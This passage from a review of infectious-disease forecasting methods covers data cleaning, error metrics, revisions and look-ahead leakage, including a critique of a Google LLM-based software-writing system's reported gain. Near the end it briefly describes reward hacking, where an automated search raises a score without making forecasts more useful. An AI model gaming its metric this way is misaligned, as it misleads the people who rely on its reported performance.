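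An incomplete count for the latest week can be a better or worse estimate of current cases than an older, complete count, depending on how many of the latest cases have been reported. Suppose cases grow by 10% a week, and the true count was 751 three weeks ago and is 1,000 in the latest week. Using the older count as the estimate gives an error of 249. If 80% of the latest cases have been reported, the incomplete count is 800 and the error is 200. If only 5% have been reported, the count is 50 and the error is 950.

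The alternative is to scale up the latest count by the share that has usually arrived:

estimated final count = current count / expected share reported.

If the first count is expected to include 5% of the final count, a first count of 3 is scaled up to 60 and a first count of 4 to 80, so one extra report adds 20 cases. To allow for this uncertainty, Beesley and colleagues also drew many plausible final counts and combined the resulting forecasts. For dengue, the 95% intervals then contained nearly 90% of outcomes, compared with about 65% when they used a single scaled-up count.

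Scaling up goes badly wrong if reporting has changed. Suppose the final count will be 1,000. If 5% of cases used to arrive at once and now 50% do, the formula gives 500/0.05 = 10,000. If the share has instead fallen from 50% to 5%, it gives 50/0.5 = 100, which is much too low but still better than the uncorrected 50. Beesley and colleagues also found in simulations that correcting too much caused huge errors, while correcting too little was still better than not correcting. Estimating the share from revisions over the past few weeks, instead of from earlier seasons, avoided most of the error.

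Reporting changed between seasons in some US states. With one of the two models, uncorrected state data gave the best weighted interval score in 25% of weeks, compared with the 14% expected if all seven methods were equally good. A correction that helps with national data can therefore be a poor choice for an individual state.

Dropping the latest weeks would also remove any spike or negative count in them, but Beesley and colleagues did not test this.

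A study of a different kind of infection suggests that correcting a few errors may be enough. *CALYPSO* (2025) describes statewide forecasts of infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. The researchers replaced faulty data from health-care facilities with correct data step by step and measured R², the share of the variation in infections that the model explained. After only a few important corrections, R² was close to its level with fully correct data. However, the researchers already had the correct values, which a forecaster looking at a suspicious case count usually lacks.

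### What a fair test of cleaning needs

To measure the effect of cleaning, a researcher has to run the same model on raw and cleaned data, score both sets of forecasts against the same values, and use only data available on each forecast date. The researcher also has to report results for anomalous and ordinary periods separately, because cleaning can improve forecasts in one and worsen them in the other. None of the five main experiments did all of this.

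| Experiment | Raw data also tested | Same targets for both | Data as available at the time | Separate results for anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring zeros and outliers in training | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Four smoothers | None described | Unclear | No | No |
| Logarithms and other transformations | Yes, as z-scores | Yes | No | No |
| Removing reporting delays | Yes | Yes | No | No |
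| Dropping or correcting recent weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Changing the target along with the input can lower the measured error without improving the forecast. In the region that reports no cases at weekends and 300 on Mondays, a forecast of 100 a day has an MAE of 57 against the reported counts but zero against their seven-day average.

The cleaning method must also use only data available on the forecast date. *Fractional-Order Hybrid SIR Forecasting of COVID-19 in Bangladesh and the United States* (Hossain and Alam, 2026) meets part of this requirement by averaging each day's count with those of the previous six days. But it uses smoothed counts in every version of its epidemic model, so its results compare different models and can't show whether the smoothing helped.

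An overall average can hide worse forecasts on ordinary days, because anomalies are rare and cause large errors, so separate results matter. Suppose a researcher makes 100 forecasts, five of them just after an anomaly. Cleaning reduces the average error of those five from 700 cases to 100. It also removes some real increases, which raises the average error of the other 95 by 20%, from 50 to 60. The overall MAE still falls by about a quarter, from 82.5 to 62.

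Cleaning should also be tested on prediction intervals, where it might help most because outliers affect intervals more than point forecasts. Of the five experiments in the table, only the one by Beesley and colleagues scored intervals. With uncorrected data, their 95% intervals contained between 2% and 60% of outcomes.

A test of data cleaning has to include enough anomalies. About 0.05% of daily case counts for US states were negative in spring 2020. At that rate, one state would have a negative count about once every five and a half years, and all 50 states together would have about nine a year, so a test on a handful of states could easily contain none.

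## What changes when the data used for scoring are cleaned or revised

Cleaning the scoring data can lower a forecast's error without changing the forecast. Suppose a region has 100 cases a day for two weeks, but a backlog raises the reported count for day 4 to 800. One forecaster predicts 100 cases every day, which matches the true number. Another predicts 150 every day, which is too high. The table shows both forecasters' errors against three versions of the counts.

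| Scoring data | Forecast of 100: MAE | Forecast of 100: RMSE | Forecast of 150: MAE | Forecast of 150: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 50 | 187 | 93 | 180 |
| Trailing seven-day mean | 50 | 71 | 50 | 50 |
| Day 4 repaired to 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Against the reported counts, the forecast of 100 cases a day is off by 700 on one of the 14 days, so its MAE is 700/14 = 50 and its RMSE is √(700²/14) ≈ 187. Taking a seven-day mean of the counts spreads that error over days 4 to 10, at 100 cases a day, which leaves the MAE at 50 but lowers the RMSE to 71. Repairing the counts reduces both to zero.

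Scoring against the reported counts also ranks the two forecasts in the wrong order by RMSE. The mean of the 14 counts is 150, and the mean is the constant forecast with the lowest squared error, so the forecast of 150 wins even though it is always too high. After smoothing, it still wins by RMSE and ties by MAE. The better forecast ranks first on both measures only when the repaired counts are used for scoring.

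Smoothing also lowers the MAE when reporting errors cancel out. Suppose there are 100 cases every day, but someone enters 150 one day and corrects the total the next, so the reported counts are 150 and 50. A forecast of 100 misses each of these counts by 50. Against the seven-day mean, it misses by only about 7 cases on the day of the typing error and again a week later.

A single anomaly can also dominate the WIS. If the forecast of 100 has an 80% interval from 80 to 120, its WIS is 2.7 on an ordinary day and 689 on day 4, which is 95% of the two-week total.

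### Percentage errors near zero

MAPE divides each forecast error by the observed count, so low counts affect it far more than spikes do. The table shows the percentage error for a forecast of 100.

| Observed count | Miss | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 700 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 90 | 900% |
| 1 | 99 | 9,900% |
| 0 | 100 | Undefined |
| −40 | 140 | 350% |

If one daily forecast is 100 cases and the other 13 forecasts in a two-week period are perfect, an observed spike of 800 gives a MAPE of 6.25%, and an observed count of 1 gives 707%. The percentage error grows without limit as the observed count approaches zero, and a single holiday without a report can make the MAPE undefined for the whole period.

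Cleaning the data removes false zeros, but small places also have many real ones, and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is undefined when the observed count is zero. In *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence*, Lucas, Vahedi and Karimzadeh (2021) forecast weekly cases in US counties, many of which reported no cases in some weeks. They therefore gave the MAPE for only the 50 most populous counties, and a result for those counties may not hold for the rest.

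The symmetric version, sMAPE, is 200% for any positive forecast when the observed count is zero, so forecasts of 1 case and 10,000 cases get the same score.

MAPE favours low forecasts even when no count is near zero. Suppose next week will have either 50 or 200 cases, with equal probability. A forecast of 50 has an expected percentage error of 37.5%, compared with 75% for a forecast of 100 and 150% for a forecast of 200. A team minimising MAPE would therefore forecast 50, but that is probably too low for a hospital to use in planning.

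### Scoring against a seven-day average

Lucas and colleagues trained their neural network, COVID-LSTM, on seven-day averages of daily cases and tested it over 17 weeks, from 31 October 2020 to 20 February 2021. For their main results, they scored its forecasts against raw weekly counts, as the Forecast Hub did. They also scored them against averaged counts. The table gives the MAE in cases per county.

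| Horizon | COVID-LSTM, raw counts | COVID-LSTM, seven-day average | Hub ensemble, raw counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 87.3 | 62.6 | 78.8 |
| 3 weeks | 121.5 | 103.8 | 155.4 |
| 4 weeks | 133.2 | 121.8 | 183.3 |

Averaging the targets cut COVID-LSTM's error by 28% at one week and by 9% at four weeks. The forecasts were the same, so none of this reduction is an improvement in forecasting. The table's one-week errors of 62.6 for COVID-LSTM and 78.8 for the ensemble are not comparable, because the first was scored against averaged counts and the second against raw counts. Against the raw counts, COVID-LSTM's one-week error was 11% higher than the ensemble's. At three and four weeks, its error was lower than the ensemble's even against raw counts, so that advantage is not a result of the averaging.

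Part of the reduction may come from the way averaging shifts the target in time. If the average is a trailing one, a week of averages covers 13 days of reports, six of them from the previous week. Those six days have three sevenths of the total weight, and the forecaster has already seen them when making a one-week forecast. Suppose a region has 100 cases a day until the forecast date and 200 a day afterwards. The raw total for the next week is 1,400, but the total of the averages is only

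4 × 200 + 3 × 100 = 1,100.

A forecast of 700 is then 400 cases too low instead of 700. At longer horizons, the averaged target is also somewhat easier to predict because it is about three days older than the raw one.

Lucas and colleagues argue that scoring forecasts against raw counts unfairly penalises models for missing swings caused by irregular reporting. Daily cases in the United States fell from 240,000 on 23 December 2020 to below 100,000 on Christmas Day and were back at 240,000 on 31 December. In Duval County, Florida, weekly cases rose by about 40% in early January and fell by a similar amount a week later.

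Their other example is less clear. Cases in Los Angeles County fell by about 40% in the week starting 16 January, which they attribute mostly to holiday cases that had inflated the previous week's count. But national cases were also declining by then, so some of the fall may have been real, and an averaged target would partly hide any real decline.

Averaging also can't correct a series that is wrong throughout. In the Johns Hopkins data, 23 Utah counties, including three with more than 100,000 people each, show no cases from April 2020 to July 2021. A forecast of zero for those counties would have had zero error against either the raw or the averaged counts.

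### Leaving anomalies out of the score

Researchers can also leave out the affected forecasts, rather than change the targets, and check whether their conclusions hold. Ray and colleagues did this for ensemble forecasts of US cases and deaths. In their main analysis, they left out only weeks with negative totals because they found it hard to define an objective standard for removing other anomalies. They applied the same rule to European countries.

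For the additional test, they looked for two kinds of problem:

- **Outliers.** They examined plots by eye and marked negative weekly counts and other values that did not seem to fit local trends. In Texas, for example, they marked low counts of deaths around holidays and a winter storm, and a catch-up in October 2021. They then removed every forecast for a marked week.
- **Large revisions.** A computer rule marked a count if its first and final values differed by at least 20 and by at least 40% of either value. A change from 100 to 150 meets this rule, but a change from 1,000 to 1,300 does not. They removed forecasts made in that week or the next three, unless the data provider had already corrected the count.

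The two rules exclude forecasts whose target was an outlier, and so a poor measure of the epidemic, and forecasts that started from a bad number that was later revised. Together they removed 531 of 19,256 combinations of place, forecast date and horizon, or 2.8%. Most of the removed forecasts had a higher weighted interval score (WIS) than the others, but the differences between ensemble methods were not unusually large for them. Removing them did not change the conclusions about which ensembles did better.

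Anomalies can raise every method's error without changing the ranking. Suppose method A has an average error of 50 on 97 ordinary forecasts, method B has 60, and both miss by 2,000 on three anomalous ones. Over all 100 forecasts, the averages are 108.5 and 118.2. Method A still ranks first, but its advantage falls from 17% to 8%. The ranking is more likely to change when only one method follows the anomalies, as the mean ensemble did in Ohio in February 2021.

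Lopez and colleagues ran similar tests on the US case forecasts. They first excluded every week whose count had changed by 2 April 2022. In a separate test, they excluded any week in which at least two of three detectors had flagged a daily count, along with the week after it. The detectors flagged 686 of 27,489 combinations of week and place, or 2.5%. Neither test notably changed the results, which compared forecasts at different stages of a wave.

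The analysis models the logarithm of the WIS, so anomalies affect it less than they would an ordinary average. In the earlier example, the score on the day of the spike is 258 times the ordinary score, but its natural logarithm is only 5.6 higher. The average WIS could therefore change even when the result on the log scale doesn't.

Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, compared ways of combining death forecasts from the Hub, and excluded whole states. They looked for reporting changes by comparing copies of the data downloaded on different dates, and found them in 15 places. Delaware, Indiana, Ohio and Rhode Island had moved deaths to earlier dates. West Virginia's total dropped sharply in May 2021, which suggested a new definition, and Missouri, Nebraska and Oklahoma had sharp increases.

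Leaving out these eight states improved the scores of all the combination methods relative to a simple mean of the forecasts. The ranking of the methods changed slightly, but the overall conclusions did not. The test probably missed some anomalies. Forecasts for Oregon and Virginia were also poor, and Taylor and Taylor could not rule out reporting changes there because they did not have a copy of the data for every week.

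Their study also shows that the same anomaly can matter more for one forecast target than another. If a backlog of 4,000 deaths is reported in the first week of a four-week forecast, the weekly forecast is 4,000 too low for that week only, but the cumulative forecast is 4,000 too low for all four weeks because the backlog stays in the total.

These three studies give fairly good evidence that a few percent of anomalous targets seldom change the ranking of *ensembles*. The evidence is weaker for individual models, whose responses to a bad count can differ far more. Comparisons with a baseline can also change considerably, as in SPATIALEPIBENCH, where many methods gained 10–25% against the baseline in the filtered scores.

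### Testing a method on data that came later

Researchers usually score forecasts against revised counts, since those are closer to what happened. This is fair if every forecaster used only the data available at the time, but not if a researcher tests a new method on past weeks and gives it the revised counts as input.

Suppose a state has 100 hospital admissions every week, but hospitals have reported only 60 of the latest week's admissions by the forecast date. A last-value forecast made that day is 60, which is 40 too low for the next week. If a researcher runs the same method a year later, when the reports are complete, the forecast is 100 and the error is zero, even though the method has not improved.

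This is a form of *leakage*, in which a test gives a method information that a real forecaster could not have had. According to *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), which studies leakage in electricity market data, Stark and Croushore showed in 2002 that testing on revised economic data can make forecast errors deceptively small. Delayed publication causes the same problem even if nobody revises the numbers. One study of electricity prices left out a useful series because its values came out two months late.

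McDonald, Bien and colleagues, in *Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?*, measured how data revisions affected forecasts of COVID-19 case rates in 306 US hospital referral regions. They trained the same models once on the data available on each forecast date and once on final data. For forecasts seven days ahead, every method's weighted interval score (WIS) was at least 8% larger with the data available at the time. The difference shrank at longer horizons, where the models relied less on the most recent data.

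Final data also helped some methods more than others. Two of the models used the share of outpatient visits that were mainly about COVID-like symptoms, each from a different data provider. The two models did about equally well with final data, but one did much worse with vintages because its provider's figures took longer to become complete. A test on final data would not have shown that the other provider was the better choice for real-time forecasting.

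The size of the problem depends on the disease and the reporting system. In New Zealand's 2025 season, the data on COVID-19 hospitalisations changed repeatedly, and most real-time estimates of the current level were higher than the estimates made at the end of the season. The two differed most near the peaks. Influenza and RSV data were far more stable, with at most one revision for any date, according to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*. A retrospective test on those two diseases would probably leak much less information from later revisions into the forecasts.

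### The Google system's 11% gain

The clearest recent case of leakage involves a Google system that writes forecasting software. Aygün and colleagues describe it in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), later published in *Nature*. The system uses a large language model to write many programs and a search procedure to improve the ones that score well. One test used COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024/25 season. The system's average WIS was 25.9, which is 11% better than the 29.1 for the CDC ensemble, the Forecast Hub's combined forecast.

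The CDC ensemble made its forecasts during the season, while the Google system made its forecasts afterwards, from data that already included later revisions. Bracher and Funk obtained Google's forecasts from its researchers and sorted them by how much the latest available count later changed. In this table, relative WIS is the Google system's average WIS divided by the CDC ensemble's, so 1 means they did equally well.

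| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| More than 1%, up to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| More than 5%, up to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| More than 10%, up to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 100% | 0.89 |

The system's WIS was 31% lower than the ensemble's where the count changed by more than a quarter, but the system had no advantage where the count hardly changed. The result is similar when the change is measured in number of admissions. The relative WIS was 1.01 where the count changed by at most one admission and 0.81 where it changed by more than 25.

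A few cases had a large effect. Bracher and Funk picked out the nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430. In those nine, the average WIS was 88 for the Google system and 189 for the ensemble. The difference adds up to

9 × (189 − 88) = 909,

which is about 20% of the total difference of 1,430 × 3.2 = 4,576. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024 account for 28% of the total, and holiday data are especially prone to revision.

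Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the whole gain. The pattern supports them, and McDonald and colleagues measured an effect of 8% or more, which shows that leakage alone can produce a gain of roughly this size. But sorting forecasts by revision doesn't fully settle the question. Without the forecasts that had revisions above 25%, the system's WIS is still 7% lower than the ensemble's. Smaller revisions can leak information too, so this remaining gain is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Weeks with large revisions may also be harder to forecast for other reasons, and a better model might gain most in those weeks. Rerunning the same programs on the data vintage from each forecast date would test the explanation directly.

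Aygün and colleagues had acknowledged that they ignored differences in the data available on each forecast date. They also argued that their gains came from better predictions, not from a statistical artefact. Bracher and Funk promise to link to any reply, but their paper contains no link.

A newer version of the system has since done well at forecasting in real time, where this kind of leakage is impossible. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes its forecasts of influenza, COVID-19 and RSV during the 2025/26 season. An ensemble of the system's programs consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' own ensembles. CDC (2026) included the influenza forecasts, under the name Google_SAI-FluEns, among those it published in February. Bracher and Funk report that the system ranked first for all three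 diseases.

This success is much better evidence for the system than the earlier 11%, but it doesn't show that the 11% was right. The new version combines several programs, while the old one selected a single model, and the relative performance of forecasting methods can change a lot between seasons.

The choice of score also matters more when the search is automated, because the software may improve the score without making the forecasts more useful, a problem called *reward hacking*. Martinson and colleagues found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this in their retrospective experiments. A search that runs on revised data has a similar weakness, since it can favour programs that rely too heavily on the latest count. Those programs would do well in the test but badly when hospitals have reported only 60 of 100 admissions.

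### Choosing which counts to score against

Which data to score forecasts against depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose a region has 700 cases in each of two weeks, but a laboratory reports 300 of the first week's cases a week late. The agency first publishes 400 and 1,000 cases, then moves the late cases back to the first week. Forecaster A predicts 700 for both weeks. Forecaster B knows about the laboratory's delay and predicts 400 and 1,000.

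| Scoring data | Week 1 | Week 2 | MAE of A | MAE of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 400 | 1,000 | 300 | 0 |
| Repaired by capping growth at 25% a week | 400 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Final | 700 | 700 | 0 | 300 |

Someone who has to explain the next official figure to the public needs forecaster B, while a manager who wants to know how many people are falling ill needs forecaster A. Neither forecaster is wrong, because they are predicting different quantities. The capped counts measure neither quantity, and scoring against them makes the two forecasts look equally bad.

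Scoring forecasts against the first published counts means that nobody can adjust the data after seeing the forecasts. It also suits users who will act on the published figure itself, for example because a rule takes effect when reported cases pass a threshold. But it favors forecasters who know the reporting schedules, and it treats a correct forecast of the epidemic as an error whenever the first report is incomplete.

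Final counts are usually the better choice for hospital planning, because a patient admitted in the first week needs a bed that week even if the hospital reports the admission late. But if an agency never moves a backlog to the correct dates, the final counts still contain the spike. In the example, they would then be 400 and 1,000, and forecaster B would again score better.

If an agency changes its case definition to include another kind of test and recalculates its old figures, forecasts made under the old definition will look too low. Scoring them against the final series would penalise forecasting teams for not predicting an administrative decision.

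The date of the data used for scoring also matters. Ray and colleagues used the series as it stood on 16 May 2022, which left at least five weeks for revisions to every target. Taylor and Taylor used values from 15 January 2022 for forecasts made as late as 8 January. Their early forecasts were therefore scored against counts that states had had more than a year to correct, and their last ones against counts that had just been published. Scoring each forecast against the data available a fixed time after its target date, such as eight weeks, would allow the same time for revisions to every count.

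Repaired counts are useful when the final series still contains anomalies and the user cares about the epidemic itself, but someone has to decide which values are anomalies. In the earlier example with 100 forecasts, removing three misses of 2,000 cases reduced method A's average error from 108.5 to 50. The lower figure is fairer if those three weeks were a backlog, but if they were the start of a wave, the repair hides the method's most important failures.

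A repair rule that replaces any count far from a seven-day average also favours models that predict smooth curves, because it makes the targets smoother. The bias is even more direct if a researcher removes targets because a forecast missed them by a wide margin. Researchers can reduce these risks by choosing the rule before they see any forecasts, applying it to every method and also publishing scores on the raw data.

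Even when a forecast's target is reliable, the latest count it was made from may not be, which raises the separate question of whether to score it. In their additional test, Ray and colleagues removed forecasts made from unreliable latest counts, but they noted that forecasters could reasonably be expected to allow for revisions. Someone using forecasts in real time can't skip the weeks with bad data, so they need a team that can recognise an incomplete count and still forecast well. A score that leaves out those weeks doesn't measure this skill.
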